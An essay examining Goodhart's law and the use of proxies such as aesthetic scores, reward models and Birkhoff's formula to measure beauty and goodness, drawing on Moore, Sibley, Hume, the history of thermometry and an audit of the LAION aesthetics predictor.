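# Measuring beauty and goodness by proxy, and why optimising the measure fails

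## What a proxy is and what it means to optimise one

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists everyday cases: people care about education but measure test scores, or care about good research but count citations. Beauty and moral goodness are harder cases because no instrument measures either directly. Anyone who wants a number has to get it from something else, such as the symmetry of a face or the answers to a questionnaire. That number may measure something other than what people had in mind, and it may stop tracking beauty or goodness once people try to raise it.

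A photography site might rank its ten thousand pictures by a "beauty score" from 1 to 10, which a program computes from the image file. The owner wants to show visitors beautiful photographs, so beauty is the *target*, the value someone cares about, and the score is the *proxy*. If the program gives marks for vivid colour and a symmetrical layout, it relies on *signs* of beauty, features that often occur with beauty but are not the same thing. It could then score a trite, saturated sunset above a beautiful picture of a harbour in fog that is grey and lopsided.

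*Optimisation pressure* is how hard anyone searches, selects or alters the pictures to get a higher score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two pictures drawn at random is, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the top scorer of ten thousand is about 3.85 above it. An owner who shows visitors only that top scorer applies far more pressure than an owner who uses the score to break ties.

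It is reasonable to use a proxy. The owner cannot look at ten thousand pictures every morning, and Neth grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. To study the effects of relying on a proxy, Neth writes the target as a function that takes a full description of the world and returns a number for how good it is. The function can represent aesthetic or moral value, even if nobody can write it out. Its scale is partly arbitrary, since doubling every value or adding ten to each leaves every comparison unchanged. Representing value this way requires assuming that there is some correct way to trade one good feature against another, which is a large assumption about beauty, and Neth sets that problem aside.

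### Four kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can miss its target. One is to be a *subset proxy*, which counts only some of the relevant features. If the target depends on *n* features, the proxy depends on *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, and the ones it leaves out are *unmentioned features*. A beauty score based on a photograph's colour and sharpness but not its subject is a subset proxy. Many real measures are too, because people include only the features they can measure.

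A proxy can also include all the relevant features but weight them wrongly. Suppose the beauty of a photograph is three times its quality of light plus its quality of composition, and the site's programmer, who doesn't know the weights, adds the two. A picture with 4 for light and 1 for composition has a true value of 13 and a score of 5. One with 1 for light and 6 for composition has a true value of 9 and a score of 7. The program therefore ranks the second picture higher, although the first is more beautiful.

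Other proxies are correlated with the target but share no features with it. The site might rank pictures by how many followers the photographer has. Popular photographers may well take better pictures on average, but popularity is not part of what makes a photograph beautiful. A photographer can therefore raise the score by buying followers, without changing any of the pictures.

Neth's list does not include proxies that predict people's verdicts, which matter a great deal for beauty scores. An *aesthetic predictor* is a model trained on human ratings to score images. Its scores may differ from the ratings people would give, and those ratings may differ from how beautiful the images are. Anyone can check the first gap by comparing the scores with human ratings left out of the training, but there is no such check for the second. The kinds of proxy also overlap, since a predictor that relies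 heavily on colour is also a partial measure, and probably a badly weighted one.

Training a predictor requires a large set of pictures that people have rated. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers and uses adjustable weights to combine those numbers into a predicted rating. A training program compares the prediction with the actual rating and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When people have compared pictures in pairs instead of rating them, the usual method is to give each picture a score and set the probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training then adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

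A scoring model is called a *reward model* when its scores are used to train a second model. For instance, an image generator produces a batch of pictures and the reward model scores them. The training program then changes the generator's weights to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, no person looks at the pictures during training. If the reward model gives something a high score for a bad reason, the generator will produce more of it.

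### Describing, selecting and altering

The same score can be harmless or harmful depending on how people use it. The mildest use is description, as when the site prints "8.7" under a photograph and nobody acts on it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call any rule that assigns numbers to states of the world a measure, and reserve "metric" for a measure that someone uses to make decisions.

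Selection is the first such use. The owner sets a threshold and puts only the pictures that score above it on the front page. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure but doesn't change the stock of pictures. Photographers mostly made them without thinking about the score, and in a collection like that, vivid colour and beauty may be fairly well correlated.

Making or altering things to score well differs from selecting among existing things because it changes what there is to choose from. A photographer can increase a picture's saturation until its score stops rising, and a generator can produce pictures that nobody would have taken. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting from intervening because an intervention can change the relationship it relies on. In their example, a model may predict wind speeds accurately across a region, but a developer who trusts it and fills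 one area with windmills can change the wind there enough to make the model wrong. They describe four mechanisms by which optimising a metric can weaken its relationship to the goal, some of which require only selection.

Old stories about Soviet factories give examples of alteration. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, recall a cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a nail factory that met its annual plan, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. In the version Bloom and Nesov tell in *Goodhart's Law*, the plan counted shoes and the factory made tiny ones. Both factories produced what the plan measured. Hood and Piotrowska themselves study a less conspicuous kind of alteration, in which British officials moved spending from one category to another to make the controlled figure look better. This could change the reported total while leaving the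 money and what it bought much the same. Hood and Piotrowska distinguish it from lying.

Even if the owner of the photography site only selects pictures and never alters them, once photographers work out what gets a picture onto the front page, they will edit their pictures accordingly.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

This problem is generally called *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and it began as a joke about the money supply.

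*Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), a professional memoir, describes research at the Bank in 1970 that found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. It held for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included deposits that paid interest. The Bank used this finding to argue that interest rates could replace direct limits on bank lending, and the new policy came in during 1971. Over the next two years the equation for M1 continued to hold, but broad money grew far faster than its equation predicted. Goodhart thinks the policy change itself was much of the reason. Banks now competed for deposits by offering much better rates, so much so that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it straight back. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead.

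Equations of this sort also broke down in most other developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart remarked on that pattern at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. The oil shock and the property crash of those years could have upset all the measures, so the remark's main support is that the chosen ones did worse than the others. That evidence is thin, because central banks tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record, and in a small field such a record usually owes something to luck. Some disappointment was likely even if no bank had changed its behaviour. Goodhart never claimed much for the remark either. A short first-person entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" resting on "some limited empirical observation".

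The wording varies from source to source. In that entry, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Hood and Piotrowska, citing a 1981 printing of the conference paper, have "start to collapse" instead of "tend to collapse". The memoir's version is specifically about governments, and in it the regularity "will collapse", which rules out the exceptions that "tend to" allows.

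The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant think that Campbell's law arguably has precedence. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect goes beyond Goodhart's remark, which was that a correlation disappears and which implies nothing about whether the economy is better or worse. One of Campbell's cases was a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the test, so the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and the teaching suffered too.

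The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Hood and Piotrowska trace it to page 308 and add that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin. In *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), Hoskin had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Over these two steps, the law lost the words "tend to" and changed from a guarded remark about statistical regularities into a rule about all measurement.

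The guarded version is easier to defend. Neth points out that the same state of affairs can sometimes maximise both the proxy and the true value, in which case pursuing the proxy does no harm. Strathern's sentence also leaves open what happens to the thing being measured, which can stay the same or even improve while the measure becomes uninformative. *Proxy failure*, in which maximising the proxy eventually lowers the true value, is a stronger claim and needs its own argument. Strathern's word "target" can also be confusing, because it refers to the figure people aim for, which is the proxy, and not to the value behind it. Bloom and Nesov avoid this confusion by stating the law in terms of optimisation pressure on a proxy for some value.

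### Substitution and divergence

In *divergence*, a score that used to track a value stops tracking it once people pursue the score. This can happen even when people know that the score is only a proxy. Bank of England officials knew that £M3 was a stand-in for inflation, but it still stopped tracking inflation once they targeted it.

*Substitution* means answering whether a thing has the signs of a value when the question was whether it has the value itself. It can happen even when nobody is optimising the measure. A visitor who sees "8.7" under a photograph and takes its beauty as settled has made the substitution, even if the site never ranks anything and no photographer has heard of the score.

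Substitution can occur even where divergence never does. A score could match beauty exactly for every picture anyone will ever take, and the visitor would still learn from it only that a picture has certain colours and proportions, or that people tend to like pictures of that sort. The visitor would still have to infer that the picture is beautiful, although the perfect match would make that inference safe.

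The two faults therefore call for different kinds of argument. To show divergence, someone has to compare the score with the target before and after people began optimising the score, which requires an independent way to assess the target. To show substitution, someone has to examine what the test measures, and a good track record does not answer the charge. In practice, substitution hides divergence. An owner who takes the score for beauty has little reason to look for a gap between them while the average on the front page keeps rising. The owner has even less reason after coming to want the high score for its own sake, a change the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

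## Why a test for the signs of beauty is not a test for beauty

Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that no test, however good, could correct the mistake of taking a high score for beauty itself. The essay is about developers who want benchmarks for an AI system's art or moral judgement, but most of the argument would also apply to a human artist or judge.

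Unless beauty and morality are purely matters of preference, people can be wrong about them. They may like bad art or make unsound moral judgements. A developer therefore can't find out whether a machine judges art well by asking users whether they agree with its judgements.

Suppose the owner of the photography site doesn't want to rely on anyone's opinion and has the program score pictures for symmetry and vivid colour. A person could know everything in the program's output and still wonder whether a picture with those signs is beautiful.

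The owner also had to choose symmetry and vivid colour over other characteristics, and that choice rests on the view that beauty is something these characteristics capture. Prewitt calls this a "subjective" stance and points out that people adopt objective tests precisely to avoid such stances. The owner could defend the choice with a further test, perhaps by showing that symmetrical pictures win more prizes, but this assumes that prizes go to beautiful pictures, which also needs support. Each defence relies on another subjective stance, and Prewitt concludes that every effort to make questions of value objective runs into this regress.

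For Prewitt, defining beauty as whatever the Politburo declares beautiful is much like defining it as whatever an algorithm predicts people will call beautiful. Either definition gives a definite answer but leaves open whether that answer is right. People sometimes have good reasons to accept an authority's decision anyway. Voters have the right to decide who becomes president, even if they choose badly. A prize jury can likewise decide who gets the money, but its decision doesn't make the winning photograph beautiful.

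Prewitt concludes from this that efforts to measure how good AI is at judging art and morality "will never tell us anything worth taking seriously". That is a much stronger claim than the steps leading up to it. A sign can be good evidence of something even though it is not the thing itself, as open umbrellas in the street are good evidence of rain.

### What a list of features leaves open

The idea that a person can know a thing's features and still wonder about its value has a famous precedent in ethics. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) considers attempts to define "good" in other terms. One proposed definition is that good things are the things we desire to desire. Someone who grants that we desire to desire A can still ask, without confusion, whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition were correct, they would be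 asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody who asks the question means anything so complicated. Moore thought every other definition would fail the same test.

Philosophers call this the open question argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, some still build theories on it while others dismiss it as crudely fallacious. A common objection is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Whether water is H₂O was once an open question for everybody, yet water is H₂O. So the argument can't prove that beauty is more than a combination of measurable features. It does suggest that nobody could establish that beauty is such a combination just by thinking about what the words mean. They would have to discover it, which would require some way of recognising beauty apart from those features.

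In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, Moore argues that people make the same mistake about beauty, usually by defining the beautiful as whatever produces certain feelings. Moore himself defines a thing as beautiful if admiring contemplation of it is good in itself. This would make beauty harder to test for, since the tester would first have to know whether the contemplation was good.

The chapter also gives a reason to distrust lists of features, whatever the right definition of beauty is. Beautiful objects are mostly complex wholes, in which a part may be worth nothing alone although the whole would be worse without it. Moore infers that no single characteristic guarantees beauty. The qualities that distinguish a beautiful object from all the others matter as much as those it shares with them, and the shared qualities alone would not make it beautiful at all. This is a problem for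 a program that gives marks for whatever beautiful photographs tend to have in common. The beauty of the picture of the harbour in fog may depend on exactly where one mast fades out, a detail that no other picture on the site shares.

*Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959) makes the case in more detail. It is about words that people need taste to apply, such as "graceful", "delicate", "garish" and "beautiful", where taste means an ability to notice things, not a set of preferences. Sibley compares these words with several other kinds. A shape is "square" if and only if it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but being good at chess can count towards it and never against it, and once someone has enough such features, nobody can reasonably deny that the word applies. In law, offer and acceptance are enough for a "contract" unless something such as fraud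 defeats them.

"Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. A person can accept every detail in a description of a vase, such as its pale pink, slight curve and light mottling, without having to admit that the vase is delicate, however long the description is. The features that usually go with delicacy are nearly the same as those that go with being insipid or anaemic, so an object with all of them may be merely washed out. Sibley adds that the same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil the delicacy of another. Naming every shade and curve separately, or replacing the names with a vast set of samples, would still not produce a rule for deciding what is delicate.

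In marginal cases, a test based on features can settle a question of taste, usually by ruling out an aesthetic word. For example, a painting that consists only of a few bars of pale blue and grey on a fawn ground cannot be garish. Sibley also allows that a sufficiently horrible description of a face might compel the verdict "ugly", and that among glasses of one kind the thinner may always be the more delicate.

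In the paper, Sibley imagines someone who works almost like an aesthetic predictor. This person has no sensitivity to delicacy and hides the fact by working out rules from careful observation. The person often says the right thing, but only by guessing, without seeing that the object is delicate. A small change in the object could upset the calculation at any time, and other people could pass off a clumsy vase as delicate with a made-up explanation and never be found out.

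This is a weaker objection to a trained model than it may seem. Sibley accepts that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features, which is why a slight alteration can ruin a picture. A model given the whole image has access to the visible features on which the picture's delicacy depends, including those that nobody could put into a rule, and nothing in the paper implies that its predictions must be poor. But it does follow that a run of correct predictions wouldn't amount to seeing delicacy, and that the model might fail without warning on pictures unlike those it learned from, though only experiments can show how often it does.

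### Beauty and prettiness

The word "beauty" may also cover more than an image can show. In *True Beauty*, Doran argues that the word has two senses. One is descriptive and concerns pleasing appearances. The other concerns living up to deeply held values, and a person can be beautiful in that sense without being good-looking. "Scientist" has two senses in a similar way. Someone who runs experiments but never revises a theory may be only technically a scientist, while someone devoted to finding the truth by observation may be a "true scientist" without ever having run an experiment. On Doran's account, prettiness has only the descriptive sense.

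Doran tested this by asking native English speakers in the United States how natural certain phrases sounded, on a scale from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). Among 243 participants, "that is true beauty" averaged 6.23 and "that is true prettiness" 2.67. But "true" sometimes just means "to a high degree", and "pretty" normally suggests a modest degree, which could also explain the result. Doran therefore ran a second study, with 246 participants, using sentences in which a woman is in one sense clearly not beautiful but ultimately is, or the reverse, and matching sentences with "pretty". The sentences with "beautiful" averaged 4.70 and those with "pretty" 3.83. The gap is in the direction Doran predicted but much smaller, and both averages are close to the midpoint of 4. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment of Doran's, in which 86 per cent of participants thought that a physically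 unattractive but morally good person could really be described as beautiful.

If that is how people use the word, a program that scores photographs of faces can at best measure the part of beauty that overlaps with prettiness. The phrases in the first study began with "that", so they were about things rather than people, but they didn't specify what kind of thing. Doran relies on examples for animals, buildings and works of art. In one, from the philosophers Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson, a leopard's spots are pretty in themselves and become beautiful to someone who understands how they hide the animal. A program scoring a photograph of the leopard would receive the same image file whether or not the viewer understood this.

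Bauhn (2025), in *Moralizing Beauty*, disputes that moral goodness can make anything beautiful, arguing that judgements of beauty and moral judgements are independent. If so, Doran's participants were probably expressing moral praise in the vocabulary of beauty. A survey of how people talk about beauty can't decide between the two positions, but it is evidence of how visitors to the photography site will understand "beauty: 8.7" under a portrait.

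### Thermometers had the same problem

Prewitt's regress seems to rule out thermometers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, wrote a book about how people came to measure temperature before they had any independent access to it, and *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes, goes through the argument. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, and that these standards did not agree. Makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. But to be sure that water always boils at the same temperature, they would have needed a working thermometer.

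Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points could still disagree between them. The NYU notes compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all of which read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, someone would have had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which no one knew. Choosing mercury therefore meant making an assumption about temperature, just as using symmetry to measure beauty means making one about beauty.

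In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got round this with a more modest test. He checked whether thermometers of a single type agreed with one another when their construction varied, and those filled with air agreed better than the others. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that such agreement is a minimum requirement, because one situation cannot have several temperatures. It was not final proof, because someone could always vary one more thing about the instruments, so physicists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

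Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Inquirers start from an imperfect position, as The HPS Podcast puts it in introducing an interview with Chang, and use what they find to correct it. In an example from the NYU notes, people first trusted instruments because they roughly matched sensations of hot and cold, and later used the same instruments to correct those sensations. So a measure can still succeed if it starts from an assumption, provided that something can later show the assumption to be wrong.

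Temperature measurement often relied on agreement between unrelated methods. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or using an air thermometer. According to the NYU summary, Chang concludes that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Shrinking clay, cooling metal and expanding air have little in common, so the methods were unlikely to share an error.

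Beauty has few checks like that. Symmetry scores, visitors' ratings and aesthetic predictors can be compared, but predictors are trained on ratings, and people usually choose symmetry as a sign of beauty because viewers like it. Two predictors trained on the same ratings could agree on every picture and share every mistake. Someone could imitate Regnault by training separate predictors on the ratings of painters, of teenagers and of people who had lived with the pictures for a year. Agreement among them would be encouraging, but if they disagreed, it would be hard to know whether any of them was faulty, because it is far from obvious that a picture has only one degree of beauty the way a bath has only one temperature.

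Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which a judgment of taste can be checked. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both. When the cask is emptied, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume observes that the two men's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but much harder to prove. Critics of poetry have no such check, so Hume offers two substitutes. A critic can appeal to general rules that the other side already accepts in its favourite works, or can wait to see whether the work keeps pleasing people. Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later, despite changes of government, religion and language that ought to have ended the popularity of a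 merely fashionable poet.

Long survival is probably the closest thing we have to an independent measure of beauty, but it is not very independent. Hume remarks elsewhere in the essay that every convert to a great writer helps to make new converts. If so, Homer's readers over two thousand years did not all judge him independently, since many of them learned to admire him from earlier admirers. Survival also can't be used to judge new work, such as a photograph uploaded today.

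### Whose liking, and after how long

If beauty were only a matter of what people like, a model that accurately predicted liking would be measuring beauty, and the case for an independent check would be much weaker. This conclusion is most tempting on the view Bauhn defends, that judgements of beauty cannot be right or wrong. On that view, a person who denies that the *Mona Lisa* is beautiful makes no factual or logical error.

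Bauhn supports this with Sibley's claim that no description obliges anyone to apply an aesthetic word, but that claim isn't enough to establish Bauhn's conclusion. Sibley notes that people don't see that a book is red by applying conditions either. They can still be wrong about its colour. Sibley also lists differences between taste and eyesight, but plainly thinks that a person can fail to see that something is graceful.

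Even if Bauhn is right, a beauty score has little authority. On this view each person's judgement expresses their own appreciation, and an average need not match anyone's. If half the raters give a picture 10 and the other half give it 2, its score is 6, which no one gave. Bauhn also holds that someone who repeats an expert's verdict on something they have never seen is reporting a judgement, not making one. A predicted rating is one step further from a judgement, since it forecasts what such reports would be.

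Hume starts from a similar view, that beauty belongs to the feelings of the person who looks or reads and not to the object, but he reaches a different conclusion. He argues that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would still seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. He concludes that some people are better placed to respond than others, and that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicacy of feeling and practice, have compared many works, and have rid themselves of prejudice.

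Those requirements are quite easy to turn into questions about a set of ratings. Hume thinks a first encounter with a work brings a flutter that confuses judgement, so critics should return to it several times and in different lights. He adds that a "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon palls. A person who has seen few paintings may also admire the bright colours of a crude one because they have nothing to compare it with. If raters give each photograph only a few seconds, their ratings record the kind of liking that Hume trusted least, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to predict it. The model might well give a high score to a trite, saturated sunset that people would tire of if they hung it on a wall.

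Prewitt anticipates the proposal to use better judges and replies that training a model on people thought to be wise also begs the question, since someone has to decide who is wise. Hume had seen this difficulty and answered that who is a good critic is a question of fact. We can find out whether critics have looked at many paintings, or are friends of the painter, without first deciding which paintings are beautiful. This answer works less well for delicacy of taste. Hume's best test for delicacy is whether a critic responds to works that many ages and nations have admired, which is circular if we then rely on those critics to confirm that the works are masterpieces. The circle resembles the one in which thermometers and fixed points were used to support each other. It is harmless only to the extent that outside evidence supports it, and for taste that evidence is the survival of works,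 which takes a long time to accumulate and also depends on things other than beauty.

Even perfect critics would sometimes disagree. Hume expects a reader to prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. He finds no fault with any of these preferences, and no standard can rank them. A site could publish separate scores for different kinds of viewer, but it could not present any one of them as the beauty of the picture.

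### How much a score can tell someone

Psychologists who design tests ask about a test's *construct validity*, the degree to which people can read a score as a measure of the attribute the test is named after. They rarely ask whether it simply is or isn't a test of that attribute. A score with middling validity is informative but not conclusive, and Prewitt's argument doesn't allow for that.

Suppose that practised viewers who lived with the photography site's ten thousand pictures for a year would call a thousand of them beautiful. Suppose that 60 per cent of those thousand score above 8, and that 10 per cent of the other nine thousand do. Then 1,500 pictures score above 8, and 600 of them, or 40 per cent, are beautiful. A picture drawn at random has a 10 per cent chance of being beautiful, so a picture that scores above 8 is four times as likely to be beautiful as one drawn at random. The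 score is therefore useful to the owner, although most of the pictures that score above 8 are not beautiful.

The owner can do this without ending the regress. The owner only needs better reason to trust the viewers' considered verdicts than to trust the score, and Prewitt's argument does not show that such verdicts are worthless. If they were, it would be hard to explain how anyone discovered that popular art is not always good. Moore rejected every definition of beauty in terms of people's feelings, but he still thought that anything a considerable number of people find beautiful probably has some beautiful quality. On his view, people disagree mostly because they attend to different qualities of the same object.

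Prewitt's further reason for the stronger conclusion is that questions of value are so entangled with every other question, and with the people who ask them, that no finite test can study them. Prewitt compares this to trying to look at both of one's own shoulders at once, which is impossible because the eyes are attached to the same body. But a person can look at one shoulder and then the other, or use a mirror, and learn a good deal about both. The comparison makes it plausible that measurement will always miss something about value, but it doesn't support the idea that measurement will miss everything.

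So it does not follow that such tests tell us nothing worth taking seriously. Prewitt's narrower claim, that people can never be confident a machine judges value better than they do, is much easier to defend. Chess players know that the best engines are better than they are because the engines win under rules that nobody disputes. When a machine and practised viewers disagree about a picture, no comparable contest can show which is right. Either side may be wrong, and a higher score on a benchmark built from human verdicts can only mean closer agreement with those verdicts.

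Even this problem may have a partial solution. Hume and Sibley both note that critics can bring people to see what they had missed, often just by pointing to a line or a colour. If a machine repeatedly pointed out things in pictures that viewers then saw for themselves, it would have some claim to be a good judge. A number alone could never give viewers this reason to trust it. The method is unreliable, because people can also talk one another into admiring things, and it would fail completely if viewers came to defer to the machine, which Prewitt finds easy to imagine.

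### A statistical factor for goodness

In all these cases somebody chose the signs, or at least the raters. Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagined using statistics to find the signs of moral goodness instead. He was inspired by DW-Nominate, a method political scientists use to place members of the US Congress on a scale. They compare voting records, find which members tend to vote together and work out how many dimensions they need to describe the pattern. Nobody labels votes as liberal or conservative beforehand, but the main dimension closely resembles the left-right divide.

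Alexander proposed replacing the congressional votes used by DW-Nominate with thousands of ordinary decisions, such as whether to drink at seventeen or phone one's parents as promised when very tired. If giving to the poor, supporting ageing parents and avoiding violence turned out to be correlated, the analysis would yield a general factor of morality on which everyone had a position. It could even identify the best person, just as DW-Nominate can identify the most liberal member of Congress.

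Alexander also saw that getting a tattoo of a flaming skull would probably cluster with a lot of immoral decisions, and so would count against a person. Suppose the factor adds 3 points for regular giving, subtracts 5 for violence and subtracts 1 for the tattoo. If two people have given generously all their lives and never hurt anyone, but one has the tattoo, that person scores 2 and the other scores 3. Because the calculation uses only which choices tend to occur together, it can't separate wrongdoing from the harmless tastes of people who are more likely than average to do wrong. Removing the tattoo from the list takes a moral judgement, and Alexander realised that people would have the same dispute over more serious items. If opposition to abortion correlated with the factor, one side would treat that as evidence about abortion, while the other would consider it as morally irrelevant as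 the tattoo.

The post then applies the idea to Nazi Germany. If Germans who gave to the poor and cared for their parents were also more likely to hide Jews, Alexander would take this as a hint that morality is in some way objective. If they weren't, it would suggest that morality is a hodgepodge of popular positions. One reader objected that the test was unfair, because a link between kindness and opposing the Nazis would count against Nazism, while a link between kindness and supporting them would count only against the factor. The reader was right about this asymmetry, but it is reasonable, because Alexander already knew that hiding Jews was right and was using that knowledge to check the factor.

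## What beauty scores reward

Whether or not signs can ever amount to beauty, anyone who relies on a beauty score needs to know which signs raise it. They can work this out on paper if the score comes from a formula, but if it comes from a trained model, they have to run pictures through the model and see which ones score well.

### Birkhoff's formula

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff published *Aesthetic Measure*, which proposed one formula for vases, tiles, melodies and poems, M = O/C, where M is aesthetic measure, O is order and C is complexity. Birkhoff thought that perceiving an object takes an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity, and that a feeling of value rewards this effort when the object turns out to have some harmony or symmetry (Douchová, 2015, *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*). He defined order and complexity differently for each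 kind of object.

For polygons, C is the number of straight lines on which all the sides lie, and the order is a sum of points:

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C

V is 1 if the polygon is symmetrical about a vertical axis and 0 if it isn't. E is 1 if the polygon looks well balanced and 0 or −1 if it doesn't. R gives up to 3 points for rotational symmetry, and HV gives up to 2 for sides that fit a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. F takes off up to 2 points for faults such as very narrow angles.

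A regular six-pointed star standing on one point has twelve sides, but they lie on only six lines, so C is 6. The star gets 1 for vertical symmetry and 1 for balance. It looks the same after every sixth of a turn, so R is half of six, or 3. Its horizontal sides fit the grid while the others cross it diagonally, which earns 1 for HV, and it has no faults. The order is therefore 6, and dividing it by C gives an M of 1. An upright square also has an order of 6 (1 + 1 + 2 + 2), but its sides lie on only four lines, so it scores 1.5, the most any polygon can get. Turning the square onto one corner cuts HV to 1 and the score to 1.25, although the shape is the same.

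Birkhoff warned that this kind of mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far", but the idea was popular. According to Science News, an article applying the measure to paintings went to newspapers in 1934 for their Sunday magazines.

Birkhoff had checked the scores only against personal judgement. When psychologists compared them with other people's ratings in the 1930s and 1940s, the results were mostly negative. *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation* (Nadal, Munar and colleagues, 2010) reports that Hans Eysenck found low correlations in 1941, and that in his data both order and complexity made people like a shape more. According to *Can aesthetic preferences be quantified?* (Yaffe, 1972), Eysenck's results were much closer to order multiplied by complexity than to order divided by it. The square and the star both have an order of 6, but the square scores higher under division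 (1.5 to 1) and the star scores higher under multiplication (36 to 24). *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015) reports an experiment in which people likewise preferred polygons with more concavities when the length of the outline stayed constant.

Harold McWhinnie, who reviewed this research in 1968, pointed out that the psychologists had asked people which shapes they preferred, rather than asking for an aesthetic judgement. Birkhoff had deliberately left personal associations out of the formula, so Douchová thinks the negative results need careful re-evaluation. But if people's preferences aren't a fair test of the formula, they can't support it either, which leaves little support for it beyond Birkhoff's own judgement.

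In a more recent test, *On the beauty of vases*, Hübner and Ufken (2023) asked 60 people, most of them students, to rate 25 vase outlines that varied in width and curvature. Birkhoff's measure for vases counts how many of their proportions are exactly 1:1 or 1:2. Near misses add nothing, and the 25 vases received only two different scores. Their correlation with the average ratings was 0.20, which could easily be chance. A later version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses had a correlation of 0.48.

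A statistical model using only width and curvature accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. Hübner and Ufken fitted its eight adjustable terms to the same 25 vases, so it would probably do worse on new ones. But people's average liking for these simple shapes was regular enough to predict, and Birkhoff had chosen the wrong rule for predicting it. People had rated how much they liked each vase, but Hübner and Ufken treat the answers as ratings of beauty, and the designers of most trained beauty scores make the same substitution.

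### How the LAION predictor learned to score pictures

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is probably the aesthetic predictor that image researchers have used most. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets, and its founder, the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew et al., 2026) reconstructs his method from code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video.

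The predictor uses CLIP, an existing model, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. CLIP gives similar lists to a picture and a description that fits it. A small network then converts the picture's list into a predicted answer to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann said in a video that he tried several networks and kept the one that worked best "just from visual inspection", and that using each set of training pictures once was also a matter of "subjective taste". These choices fit Prewitt's argument that somebody's subjective stance lies behind every objective test of beauty.

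About 60 per cent of the 428,632 training pictures came from dpchallenge.com, an English-language website where photographers enter competitions and vote on one another's work. These pictures averaged about 210 votes each. Another 34 per cent were pictures that AI enthusiasts had generated with an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and then rated. Of the 294 raters, the 50 most active supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. The last 6 per cent were pictures from the web, collected to improve the scoring of images that contain text. Eighteen volunteers rated them. In both smaller sets, a typical picture had only one rating.

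The raters had not all answered the same question either. The competition voters judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skyscapes. The researchers who first collected those votes found that entries on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A model trained on the raw scores could therefore learn to mark down frightening pictures even when they are good.

### Which pictures score above 6.5

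LAION ran the predictor on 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. Among those with English captions, about 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and roughly one in 1,900 of these, or about 625,000, scored at least 6.5. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected by score. Taylor and colleagues used 6.5 as the threshold in their audit because computer vision researchers commonly treat images that score at least this high as high-quality.

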